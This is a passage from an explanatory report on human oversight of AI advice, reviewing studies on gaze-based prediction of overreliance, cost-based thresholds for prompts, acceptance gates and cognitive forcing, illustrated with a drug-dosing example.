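| 90% | 0.030 | 2.8 |
| End | 0.024 | 2.5 |

The error fell sharply at the halfway point and barely changed after that, so Cao and colleagues conclude that reliance can be predicted about halfway through the task, which would leave time to intervene.

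Gaze explains only part of the sharp fall, which came exactly when initial agreement was added to the models. Software can calculate initial agreement from clicks. In the halfway model, initial agreement was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient 13 times its standard error, compared with 2.7 times for shifts of gaze onto the AI's suggestion. More of these shifts went with closer agreement, so gaze did add some information, but designers should compare any model that uses gaze with one that uses only clicks.

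The model would be less accurate in a working interface for two reasons. First, it relies on the point when a user is halfway through and on the total time, which is used to calculate one of its strongest predictors. Software can't determine either until the user has finished. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would have to estimate progress, which is easy when it can count coloured squares but harder in medical diagnosis. Second, they chose the predictors using all the trials, including those on which they later tested the models, which tends to make test results better than they would be on fresh data.

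The larger difficulty is that the model predicts reliance, not overreliance. High agreement is desirable when the AI is right, and a participant may reach the AI's answer independently. The researchers estimated how often reliance went wrong by comparing each final answer with the participant's unaided work and the AI's suggestion. In 272 of 342 trials, the final answer was at least as accurate as the better of the two. An interface should intervene in the other 70 trials, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify them, and the model was not trained to recognise them.

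Cao and colleagues suggest estimating how likely the user and the AI are each to be right, then judging whether the predicted reliance is too high. They also suggest looking for gaze that indicates mindless reliance, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' approach to verification. Predicted agreement only indirectly measures whether a clinician saw the kidney result.

### Personalised and general models

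People look at the same screen in different ways, so a model trained on one group may work badly for someone new. In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared general models with models trained separately for each person. Thirty participants judged 154 captions supposedly from an AI system. Half the captions contained one wrong word. The models used gaze and pupil measurements to predict whether the participant would agree with each caption.

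The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of disagreements and the share of agreements that a model identifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. After a weak first attempt, they tried all nine combinations of three sets of gaze features and three recording lengths.

| Gaze model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| General, first attempt | 0.551 |
| Personalised, first attempt | 0.573 |
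| General, after selecting features and recording length | 0.570 |
| Personalised, same setting for everyone | 0.616 to 0.631 |
| Personalised, best setting for each person | 0.684 |

In the headline comparison, personalised models scored 0.684 and general ones 0.570. But the higher figure uses the best of nine results for each person, and some of those results will have been best by luck. Selim and colleagues found that each person's best setting beat that person's other settings for all 30 people, which is bound to happen when the best is chosen afterwards. With one setting for everyone, the advantage of personalised models shrinks to between 0.046 and 0.061, so personalisation probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

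Even at 0.684, a model misclassifies almost a third of cases on average, and the researchers say this doesn't yet support fully automated detection in real systems. Personalisation also requires a lot of data. Each participant supplied about 136 usable judgements, and a hospital would have to collect a similar number from every clinician. Adding facial video was more intrusive and made the predictions worse.

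Disagreement is also different from insufficient inspection. People who disagree with a caption have usually compared it with the picture, but people who agree may have either checked carefully or accepted the caption without looking. The models put both kinds of agreement in the same category. A system that detects disagreement could prompt the AI to offer an alternative, but one that detects careless acceptance would need examples of it.

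### Fitting the rule to the case

The required evidence should depend on the decision. A clinician prescribing enoxaparin should look at kidney function, but requiring this for a drug whose dose doesn't depend on the kidneys wastes time. The software can take the list of required areas from each drug's dosing rules. Dropping the kidney check whenever the stored result looks normal would be risky, because in the example that result is wrong.

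Experience should affect how long users must look at information more than which information they must see. A specialist may recognise a dangerous kidney result at a glance, while a trainee may need to look up what the number means. For both, earlier looks should count unless the values have since changed. A rule that requires users to look at certain areas for a short minimum time, and to look again after any change, would handle all these cases without a trained model. A model makes more sense when users can verify a recommendation through many different sequences of looks, as in drone monitoring, and the designer has enough labelled examples.

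Designers can also adjust a rule to the individual. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that records operators' gaze as they watch robots perform different tasks, then helps them explain what caused their gaze to shift. It uses the explained shifts to extrapolate a broader profile of each operator's attention, which could later be used to calibrate a monitoring interface. Asking operators for reasons gives the designer information that gaze data lacks, such as whether an operator looked at a robot because it had stopped or because it was moving fast.

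A profile of a user's habits is a poor standard for how much they should check. If a clinician rarely looks at kidney function and the software treats this as normal, it will stop responding to the lapse it was meant to catch. The task should therefore determine which facts the user must check, and the profile should adjust only for details such as reading speed and the tracker's error for that user.

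## Setting the threshold for a response

Every definition of insufficient inspection requires a threshold. A dwell rule needs a minimum time, and a model that estimates the probability of a skipped check needs a probability at which the interface responds. The best-tested threshold comes from experiments on forgotten steps in clerical tasks. Nobody has tested a threshold as thoroughly on AI advice, so the calculations below for that case use invented figures.

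### False triggers and missed triggers

Suppose a model scores each decision in the dosing example from 0 to 1 for how likely the clinician is to have skipped required evidence. If the interface responds to any score above 0.2, it will catch most skipped checks but also interrupt many clinicians who looked at everything. Raising the threshold to 0.9 will make those unnecessary interruptions rare, but the interface will then miss many skipped checks. With a given model, the designer can reduce missed triggers only by accepting more false triggers.

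A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. To draw one, the designer needs a set of cases in which someone has established, independently of the trigger, whether the inspection was sufficient. For each possible threshold, the designer plots the share of insufficiently inspected cases that set off the trigger (vertical axis) against the share of sufficiently inspected cases that set it off (horizontal axis). A perfect trigger would reach the top left corner, catching every insufficient inspection with no false alarms. A trigger that fires at random lies on the diagonal.

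The area under this curve is the AUC. By this measure, the gaze models in the fact-checking experiment did little better than guessing. Even when Sun and colleagues added questionnaire answers about each person's background, experience with AI and trust in technology, the best AUC across all conditions was only 0.66. Changing the threshold cannot make such a model much better than guessing, because every point on its curve is close to the diagonal.

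### When a response is worth its cost

The curve shows which combinations of false and missed triggers are possible, but choosing between them requires knowing how much harm each type does. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong and the user hasn't checked it. Let c be the harm from an interruption, L the harm from an accepted error, and g the chance that a response leads the user to correct an error they would otherwise have accepted.

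The interface pays c every time it responds. It gains only if there is an unchecked error (probability p) and the user then corrects it (probability g), which saves L. The expected saving is therefore p × g × L, and responding is worthwhile when

p × g × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (gL).

If an interruption takes 10 seconds, half of the prompts about unchecked errors lead to a correction, and an accepted error takes an hour to repair, the threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 3,600), or about 0.6%. The interface should then respond even when the interruption is very probably unnecessary. If the repair takes only a minute, the threshold rises to 33%. A response that users mostly ignore has a low g, which also raises the threshold.

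*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) had already applied this reasoning to email. It proposed that a computer should announce a new message only when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. It counted only the benefit of reading the message sooner than the user would have read it anyway. The value of a gaze-contingent prompt likewise depends on whether the user would have looked without it. A clinician who hasn't yet looked at the kidney result may be about to, so a prompt in the first second has little value. A prompt is worth more when the clinician clicks "accept", because an unprompted look is then very unlikely.

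### What 400 prompts achieve

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong. Users fail to inspect 40% of the recommendations, and are equally likely to skip right and wrong ones. The trigger catches 85% of uninspected recommendations and wrongly fires on 10% of inspected ones. The calculation also assumes that users who inspect a wrong recommendation always notice the error, and that users who don't inspect it always accept the recommendation.

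| | Recommendations | Prompts | Prompts about wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninspected | 400 | 340 | 17 |
| Inspected | 600 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 20 |

Twenty recommendations are both wrong and uninspected (5% of 400), and the trigger catches 17 of them. If users correct half of those 17, the interface prevents 8.5 errors with 400 prompts, or about 47 prompts per error. It is therefore worth having only if accepting an error does more harm than 47 interruptions, which take about eight minutes at 10 seconds each. A wrong dose of a blood thinner easily does more harm than losing eight minutes, but a misfiled document may not.

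In 340 of the 400 cases that triggered a prompt, the user really had skipped the check, but the advice was right in 323 of them. Better eye tracking would barely help, because the main obstacle is that wrong advice is rare. A perfect gaze trigger would still produce 400 prompts, one for each uninspected case, and would avert 10 errors, one for every 40 prompts.

*RESCUE* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software that stops a robot when it predicts failure. It derives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping the robot is still better than never intervening. In the example here, if an error is as bad as 60 interruptions, averting 8.5 errors justifies up to 510 prompts. Skipped checks account for 340 of these, which leaves 170 for false triggers, so the trigger could fire on up to 28% of inspected cases. If an error is as bad as 40 interruptions, averting 8.5 errors justifies only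 the 340 prompts for skipped checks, which leaves none for false triggers.

An average of 47 prompts per error can also mislead a designer about where to put the threshold. These are three possible points on the trigger's ROC curve:

| Threshold | Uninspected cases caught | Inspected cases prompted | Prompts | Errors averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 252 | 6 |
| Medium | 85% | 10% | 400 | 8.5 |
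| Lenient | 95% | 30% | 560 | 9.5 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one adds 148 prompts and averts 2.5 more errors, or 59 prompts per error. Moving from medium to lenient adds 160 prompts and averts only one more. If an error is as bad as 50 interruptions, the medium threshold is worthwhile on average, but the strict one is better because each additional error averted at medium takes more than 50 prompts. The designer should lower the threshold only as long as the additional errors averted outweigh the added interruptions.

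The result also depends on the assumption that people skip checks equally often for right and wrong advice. In the pharmacy experiment described earlier, people looked at the evidence longer when the advice was wrong. If users still skipped 400 checks overall but skipped only 20% of the checks on wrong advice, the same 400 prompts would avert about four errors, or one error per 94 prompts.

### Putting a figure on the interruption

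A prompt disrupts the user's work because the user has to read it and then resume the interrupted task. It is more disruptive when the user is concentrating. Horvitz and colleagues therefore treated the disruption as an average over the user's possible states of attention, such as focused writing or casual browsing, weighted by the probability of each. They inferred those states from the user's calendar, the sounds in the room and the activity on the computer. An interface with an eye tracker could make a similar estimate, but inferring the user's mental state would carry the legal risks described earlier.

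In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied the burden AI agents place on users by interrupting them with questions while carrying out tasks. Each question adds one unit of burden, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already answered it. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. A prompt to look at a result that the clinician has just read would score high on this measure, so false triggers may be more burdensome than useful prompts, but the formula above uses a single c for both.

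Zhang and colleagues also tested a fixed limit on the number of questions. In simulated customer service, limits of one to three questions per task reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they achieved with unlimited questions. A limit suits designers who can't agree on c. If a hospital decides that clinicians will tolerate 80 prompts per 1,000 recommendations, the designer can set the threshold so that only the 80 or so cases with the highest p × g × L trigger a prompt. However, the simulated customers never grew tired of questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many prompts real people will tolerate.

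### Using the aid's own uncertainty

Because most prompts concern correct advice, the interface needs information on which recommendations are likely to be wrong as well as which ones the user skipped. Many AI systems can attach a confidence estimate to each recommendation. Suppose the system in the example marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 35 of the 50 wrong ones. Users skip 40% of the checks in both groups, as before.

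| When the interface prompts | Prompts | Unchecked errors caught | Errors averted | Prompts per averted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| When gaze sets off the trigger | 400 | 17 | 8.5 | 47 |
| When the advice is uncertain | 200 | 14 | 7 | 29 |
| When both conditions hold | 80 | 11.9 | 6 | 13 |

Combining gaze with uncertainty cuts prompts by 80% compared with gaze alone, but averts about 30% fewer errors. With these figures, uncertainty alone is also more efficient than gaze alone, and it needs no camera. A designer should therefore test uncertainty alone first, then measure how much gaze adds.

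Never prompting users to check confident advice is a crude rule. The 320 prompts it removes would have averted about 2.5 errors, or one per 125 prompts. The interface should keep these prompts if an error does more harm than 125 interruptions. It can estimate p for each case by multiplying the probability that the advice is wrong by the probability that the user skipped the check, provided the two are independent. A dose with a 10% chance of being wrong and a 60% chance of being unchecked has a p of 6%. A confident recommendation with a 1% chance of being wrong never has a p above 1%, even if the user looked at nothing.

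*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) adds a second threshold, for answers that are probably wrong. It analyzes when to accept an AI model's answer, reject it or run a thorough check, given an easily obtained estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. If accepting a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having to run a check, and rejecting a correct one is four times as bad, the best policy is to accept above 95%, reject below 25% and check in between. An interface could therefore withhold very doubtful recommendations instead of asking the user to verify them.

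All of this fails if the system is confident when it is wrong. If the 200 uncertain recommendations contained only 10 of the 50 errors, no more than a random selection would, the combined trigger would again need 47 prompts per averted error and would avert fewer than two errors in total. A system that only overstates its confidence is easier to fix. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that gave confidence figures spread evenly between 50% and 95% but was right only 64% of the time. Its more confident answers were still more likely to be right, so a designer could use a record of past answers to convert its stated confidence into realistic probabilities.

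Showing the uncertainty to users is different from using it inside the trigger. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with an AI more often than no marking did. Marking it on the relations between facts made them check outside sources less, possibly because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. An uncertainty-based trigger could have a similar effect, since users might learn that no prompt means the system is confident.

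The threshold could also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. Interventions timed by users' own trust ratings reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. But the researchers could not predict high and low trust accurately enough from the interaction record alone, so an interface would have to keep asking users how much they trusted the AI.

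### Forgotten final steps: a threshold tested in real time

Researchers studying postcompletion errors have used a gaze threshold from a statistical model in a working interface. People make these errors when they forget a last step after achieving their main goal, for example by leaving their card in a cash machine after taking the money.

In *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements* (2008), Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton had 38 students fill orders for ships on a computer. The students entered details in several parts of the screen, processed the order and saw a message that it had gone through. They then had to click "complete contract", which was easy to forget because the message made the order look finished. To produce more errors, the researchers sometimes interrupted the students with 15 seconds of mental arithmetic. Students forgot the final click 51% of the time when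 an interruption came just before it, and 3% of the time in orders without interruptions.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

log-odds of error = 0.12 + 0.63 × (number of fixations) − 5.7 × (1 if the user looked at the final button, otherwise 0) − 0.001 × (time in milliseconds)

Each further fixation before the next click is a sign that an error is more likely, because it suggests that the user is searching and the memory of the final step is fading. An error is much less likely if the user has looked at the button. The time term was not statistically significant. The 2008 paper's table gives a starting value of −5.62, but *Developing a Predictive Model of Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2009) gives 0.12. The 2009 value fits the 2008 finding that people who hadn't looked at the button had about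 an even chance of error after only a few fixations.

If a user makes five fixations of 250 milliseconds each without looking at the button, the log-odds are 0.12 + 3.15 − 1.25 = 2.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%. If one of the five fixations lands on the button, the log-odds are −3.68 and the probability is about 2%.

In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) chose a threshold by applying the model to new students doing the same task. They picked the point on the ROC curve closest to the top left corner, which corresponded to a predicted probability of 75%. They then tested the same model and threshold on a second task, in which students filled orders to buy and sell shares.

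| | Ship orders | Share orders |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 36 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Errors caught | 15 of 18 | 25 of 27 |
| False alarms | 11 of 208 correct steps | 37 of 365 correct steps |

The model ranked cases well on a task it had not been fitted to, which few of the gaze models for AI reliance have been shown to do, but its probabilities were less accurate. If they had been right, at least 75% of the flagged cases would have been errors. Only 58% (15 of 26) were errors in the ship task and 40% (25 of 62) in the share task. When Ratwani and Trafton fitted a new model to the share task in their 2009 paper, its best threshold was 30%. A designer therefore needs to check how often errors occur at each predicted probability before reusing one model's threshold for another or comparing a model's output with c/(gL).

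Choosing the point closest to the corner gives equal weight to the model's two error rates and ignores how often users make errors. Students doing the ship task without interruptions forgot the final step only 0.6% of the time. If the model's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same under those conditions, 1,000 steps would produce about 58 alerts, only five of them for real errors. The researchers acknowledge that a high-risk workplace might choose a lower threshold to miss fewer errors, though this would cause more false alarms and might reduce trust in the system.

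In the real-time test, 30 more students did the ship task, half of them with the model running. The software recalculated the probability after every fixation, using only the number of fixations and whether the student had looked at the button. When the probability reached 75%, a large red arrow appeared, pointing to the button. Students without the model forgot the final step 17 times in 180 opportunities (9.4%), and those with it forgot three times (1.7%). The arrow appeared on 13.9% of final steps, or about 25 times, which is fewer than two arrows for each error prevented. It did not appear for two of the three remaining errors, and the third occurred despite the arrow.

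This is good evidence that a gaze trigger can work fast enough to prevent a mistake, but not evidence about overreliance, because the students had no recommendation to accept or reject. They made procedural slips, forgetting a final step they knew. The arrow could point to the right action because the right action was always the same. An interface for AI advice can point to the kidney result, but the clinician still has to read it, understand it and decide that the dose is wrong, so g will probably be much lower. Ratwani and Trafton don't expect the model to work even for other procedural errors, such as repeating a step.

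The experiment also had no group that saw the arrow at every final step or at random ones, so it shows that the whole system reduced errors, but not how much of that reduction came from the gaze threshold.

### Learning when to highlight from simulated gaze

A designer can let software learn when a response is worthwhile instead of setting a threshold by hand. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, did this for a screen that shows eight values for each of four delivery drones, such as battery level, speed and whether the rotors work. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher total reward.

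The simulation tracks the true values and what an imaginary operator believes them to be. At each step, the drones' values change and the software chooses which icons to highlight. A model of visual attention, adapted to drone monitoring in earlier work, then estimates how likely the operator is to look at each icon. The simulation picks one icon at random according to those probabilities. The operator's belief about that icon becomes correct, while the other beliefs gradually go out of date.

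The reward at each step is

R = −Σ w × |true value − believed value| − H × (number of highlights).

The sum covers all 32 values on the screen. The weight w reflects how important each value is. For example, w is 100 for rotor status (0 or 1, depending on whether the rotors work) and 1 for the distance to the drone's target. The penalty H, set at 500, represents the demand a highlight places on the operator's attention, so it corresponds to c in the threshold rule.

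If a rotor fails and the operator doesn't know, the penalty is 100 points per step. Showing a highlight for one step carries a penalty of 500, so it is worthwhile only if it gets the operator to notice the failure more than five steps sooner. Klößner and colleagues deliberately set the highlight penalty, H, higher than the immediate penalty for any single gap in the operator's knowledge, so the software has to learn to account for penalties in later steps.

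In one simulated episode, a drone flew into dangerous wind while a failed rotor started working again. The software highlighted only the rotor. The simulated operator happened to look at the wind and then at the rotor. Because the operator now knew about both, the software removed the highlight, even though the wind was still dangerous. A simple rule that highlights every critical value for five seconds would have kept drawing attention to the wind.

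In other episodes, the software showed no highlight where one would probably have helped. The researchers explain that the software learns to withhold highlights if H is too high or if the attention model predicts that the operator won't look at the highlighted icon. The second cause is awkward because an operator who is slow to respond might need a stronger signal instead of none.

The reward is also calculated as if one look gives the operator a correct belief. In the air traffic simulation described earlier, people often looked at a warning and still failed to see or understand it. The reward weights errors of equal size equally, so mistaking a 15% battery charge for 25% counts the same as mistaking 80% for 90%, although only the first is likely to endanger the drone.

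Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the software on people. They have only assessed its behaviour informally with the simulated operator, and they plan to study how much that behaviour depends on the realism of the simulated gaze. The task also contains no recommendation to accept. For AI advice, the closest equivalent would be a reward that counts the facts the user doesn't know about the evidence behind each recommendation, weighting each fact by how likely it is to change the decision.

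## Delaying acceptance until the evidence has been looked at

An acceptance gate is the strictest response to insufficient inspection. Users can ignore a prompt, but a gate keeps the accept button inactive until they have at least looked at the evidence. Researchers have tried gaze gates on web security decisions, but the experiments on slowing acceptance of AI advice did not use eye tracking. The likely effect of a gaze gate on AI advice therefore has to be inferred from both sets of studies.

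### How a gate decides when to unlock

The software must locate the evidence on the screen before a gate can register a look at it. An eye tracker reports gaze positions on the screen, but a web page stores each element's position relative to the page. To match the two, the software adds the position of the browser window and corrects for scrolling and zoom. If the clinician in the dosing example scrolls the kidney result out of view, the gate cannot count a look at the result until it is visible again.

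Javed and Shehab (2017), in *Look Before You Authorize*, built a browser extension that makes users look at the permission text before they answer a Facebook app's request for their data. When the request dialog opens, the extension disables both the "Allow" and the "Deny" button. It receives ten gaze readings a second and enables the buttons after 30 in a row fall on the permission text, which takes about three seconds. Javed and Shehab call each reading a fixation, but a fixation in the usual sense spans several readings, so the extension applies a minimum dwell rule. It also assumes that the browser fills the screen, so moving the window would make it count looks at the wrong place.

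A gate for AI advice should differ from this one in three ways. It should leave the reject button active, because a clinician who already doubts the dose shouldn't have to pass an eye-tracking check to reject it. It should lock the accept button again when a new kidney result arrives. It should also show which item the clinician hasn't looked at yet, since an inactive button with no explanation looks like a fault.

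The rule determines how much careful users notice the gate. If it requires 0.2 seconds on each of the three areas, a clinician who reads all three values will usually have unlocked the button before reaching for it. If it requires three seconds on each, the same clinician has to look for nine seconds before the button unlocks.

### EyeBit: a gate on web forms

An earlier system was meant to protect people from phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one to steal passwords. Miyamoto, Iimura and colleagues (2016), in *EyeBit*, analysed the eye movements of 23 people and found that novices tended not to check the browser's address bar. They reasoned that teaching people to read web addresses does little good unless they also make a habit of looking at them. Their browser extension therefore disables every input form on a website until the user has looked at the address bar.

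Miyamoto and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. According to Javed and Shehab's summary, people easily learned to use the system and became more accurate at detecting phishing sites.

Miyamoto and colleagues also discuss the inconvenience EyeBit could cause. Because it locks every form, someone who only wants to use the search box on a familiar site has to look at the address bar first. Most of these looks don't prevent anything, just as most prompts in the earlier calculation concerned correct advice. Locking only password and payment fields would remove many of them.

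Looking at the address bar doesn't guarantee a better judgement, either. In *Tracking users' fixations when evaluating the validity of a web site*, people judged whether web pages were genuine, first without guidance and then with an instruction to look at the address bar. The instruction made them look at it more often and for longer, but they judged the fraudulent pages only slightly better and the genuine ones no better. A fraudulent address can begin with a bank's name, so a person who doesn't know which part of an address identifies the owner can read all of it and still not spot the fraud.

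### A gaze gate compared with a fixed wait

Keeping the buttons inactive for a few seconds could also slow people down, and it requires no eye tracker. Javed and Shehab tested this alternative in two experiments. In each, some participants used the normal dialog, some had to wait three seconds before they could click, and some had to look at the permission text until the gaze gate opened.

The first experiment had 60 participants. Javed and Shehab told them they were evaluating an eye-controlled browser and asked them to install three Facebook apps, in which they would use their eyes to select pictures, draw or play a game. Participants could decline any of the apps. All three apps asked for access to the user's public profile. The game, which always came last, also asked for the user's Social Security number, which Facebook apps never request. Afterwards, participants selected from a list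 the permissions they thought the apps had requested.

The second experiment tested whether the gate still worked after repetition. Another 45 people answered 30 dialogs in a row, which took two to three minutes. The first 20 dialogs asked only for the public profile, and the last ten also asked for the Social Security number.

| | Normal dialog | Three-second wait | Gaze gate |
|---|---|---|---|
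| **First experiment (20 people per group)** | | | |
| Share of permissions identified | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Gaze readings on the permission text | 14.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| People who refused the dangerous permission | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Second experiment (15 people per group)** | | | |
| Share of permissions identified | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Gaze readings on the text, last ten dialogs | 16.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
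| Share of dangerous requests refused | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

In the first experiment, people with the gaze gate identified more than twice as many permissions as people in either of the other groups, and both differences were statistically significant. In the second, people with the gate did significantly better than people who had to wait, but their advantage over people with the normal dialog could have been due to chance.

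The wait did not improve identification in either experiment. This is surprising in the first, where people who had to wait looked at the text almost as much on average as people with the gate. However, the amount of looking varied far more among those who waited (a standard deviation of 30 readings, compared with 7 for the gate), as some studied the text at length and others barely looked at it. The gate raised the minimum amount of looking, which a fixed wait can't do. In the last ten dialogs of the second experiment, people who had to wait looked at the text hardly more than people who could click immediately, so many of them were probably letting the time pass.

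The gate had much less effect on what people decided. In the first experiment, three of the 20 people with the gate refused to share their Social Security number, and nobody in the other groups did. The difference had a p-value of 0.04, but Javed and Shehab set the threshold at 0.016 because they were testing several outcomes. Even 0.04 probably overstates the evidence, because the test they used is unreliable when so few people refuse. If three refusals were scattered at random among the 60 participants, all three would fall in the same group about 10% of the time.

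In the second experiment, the refusal rates did not differ significantly either (p = 0.754). The gate group's reported standard deviation, 0.526, is impossibly large for 15 shares with a mean of 0.32, so the standard deviation, the mean or both must be wrong.

### Why people saw the request and still accepted it

Most participants in the first experiment said afterwards that they had noticed the request for their Social Security number and found it strange. They accepted it anyway because they were in a laboratory and trusted the experimenter. Some thought that the app wouldn't work unless they accepted everything, even though the researchers had told them they could decline. The refusal rate therefore reflects trust in the experimenter as much as the effect of the gate. Javed and Shehab suggest a better test, in which people choose among several apps that request different permissions.

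The same thing could happen at work. A clinician who assumes the hospital has vetted its software may read the creatinine clearance of 24, suppose the system has already allowed for it, and accept the dose. A gaze gate does not correct that assumption because it only gets the clinician to look at the number.

The instruction to look could also explain part of the gate's effect on identification. Javed and Shehab asked the gate group to look at the permission text to activate the buttons, whereas the wait group only had to wait. Being told that the text mattered might have been enough to make people read it. A comparison group given the same instruction but no gate would separate the two explanations.

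Finally, the groups were small. Three refusals among 20 people are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the gate might prevent very few of the mistakes or more than a third of them.

A quick gate can be justified even if it leads users to correct only a modest share of the errors they would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a gate takes four seconds, that share is 15%, and each error takes an hour to repair. The earlier threshold rule, c/(gL), then gives 4 / (0.15 × 3,600), or about 0.7%. The gate would be worthwhile wherever the chance of an unchecked error is higher than that.

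### Cognitive forcing without gaze

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that users have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals and the wrong one in the rest.

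Some participants received the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence. The forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or click a button to request it. Each participant used two of the designs and also answered some questions without AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start chose the same ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid a little under half of the harm from the wrong advice. The effect was smaller when Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement. People then followed the wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, and the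 difference was not significant. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not improve performance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that reveals the advice. Buçinca and colleagues' wait delayed the advice itself, which gave people time to form their own answer, whereas Javed and Shehab's participants could already see the dialog while they waited.

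Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

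Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance, but those questions were significantly better than only the what-if questions, which had the highest rate of overreliance. None of the forcing designs differed significantly from the control. The group that considered assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy, but after the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between individuals, that group's odds of judging the AI's work correctly were less than half the control group's. Because these results are inconsistent, it is unclear whether the questions about assumptions helped.

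*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with little inclination for effortful thinking. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

Another form of forcing is a partial explanation, which leaves users to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. It also cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. If the same is true of gates, a designer should make the check easier as well as compulsory. Placing the current kidney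 result next to the recommended dose makes the check easier, whereas a delay only slows acceptance.

A gaze gate could also withhold the recommendation instead of the accept button. The clinician would see the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs first, and the recommended dose would appear after they had looked at each. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, without eye tracking, that answers food scientists' questions from a database of published findings and shows the retrieved evidence before the answer. The team had watched five people use an ordinary chat interface and seen signs of anchoring on the AI's answer. Some of the six researchers who tried the new tool did inspect the evidence first.

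That study was qualitative and too small to establish whether people made fewer errors. It did find that people couldn't verify information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Gates have the same limit, because if nobody has recorded that the patient takes another blood thinner, users who are made to check the drug list still won't find out.

### Requiring an answer instead of a look

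Unlike gaze gates, some gates can require users to show that they have understood the evidence. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) tested such gates on links in emails. In the main experiment, 1,573 people in the United States played an office worker handling an inbox of 14 emails, three of which were phishing attempts. Some had no help. Others saw the web address again after clicking a link and had to confirm it, or had to drag pieces of the address back into place.

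The remaining participants had to identify the domain (the part of the address that shows which site it leads to) by picking it from a list, highlighting it or retyping it. If their answer was wrong, the software showed them the mismatch and had them choose whether to continue.

| Step after clicking a link | Phishing links visited | Legitimate links visited | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 90.6% | – |
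| Confirm the address | 57.2% | 87.9% | 3 seconds |
| Drag the pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% | 6–7 seconds |
| Identify the domain | 35.0% | 82.1% | 6–10 seconds |

Dragging the pieces into place took about as long as highlighting the domain but protected people no better than a simple confirmation. Lain and colleagues designed the dragging task so that nobody could get it wrong, which meant it could not expose a misunderstanding. When people had to identify the domain of a phishing link, their most common mistake was to give the domain of the company it imitated. That mistake showed where they thought they were going, and the software could correct them. Retyping was especially good at exposing misspelled addresses, because people typed the correct spelling without noticing the difference. People who retyped the address visited 17% of the misspelled links, compared with 79% for people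 who had no help.

These experiments concern links whose addresses an attacker chose to mislead users, whereas AI advice is usually wrong by accident. The method still carries over to the dosing example. If the interface prompts the clinician to enter the latest creatinine clearance and they type 65 from memory, the software can flag that the new result is 24. A gaze gate could have opened after a glance at the 24, and nobody would have discovered that the clinician had misread or forgotten it.

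Requiring an answer takes longer than requiring a look, and Lain and colleagues recommend using their tasks only sporadically, in places that need high security. Gaze tracking could help decide when to use them. For example, the accept button could work as normal if the tracker has recorded a look at the current kidney result, and otherwise the clinician would have to type the value. Most careful users wouldn't have to type anything, but the system wouldn't catch a clinician who looked at the result and misread it.

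### Hard gates, soft gates and overrides

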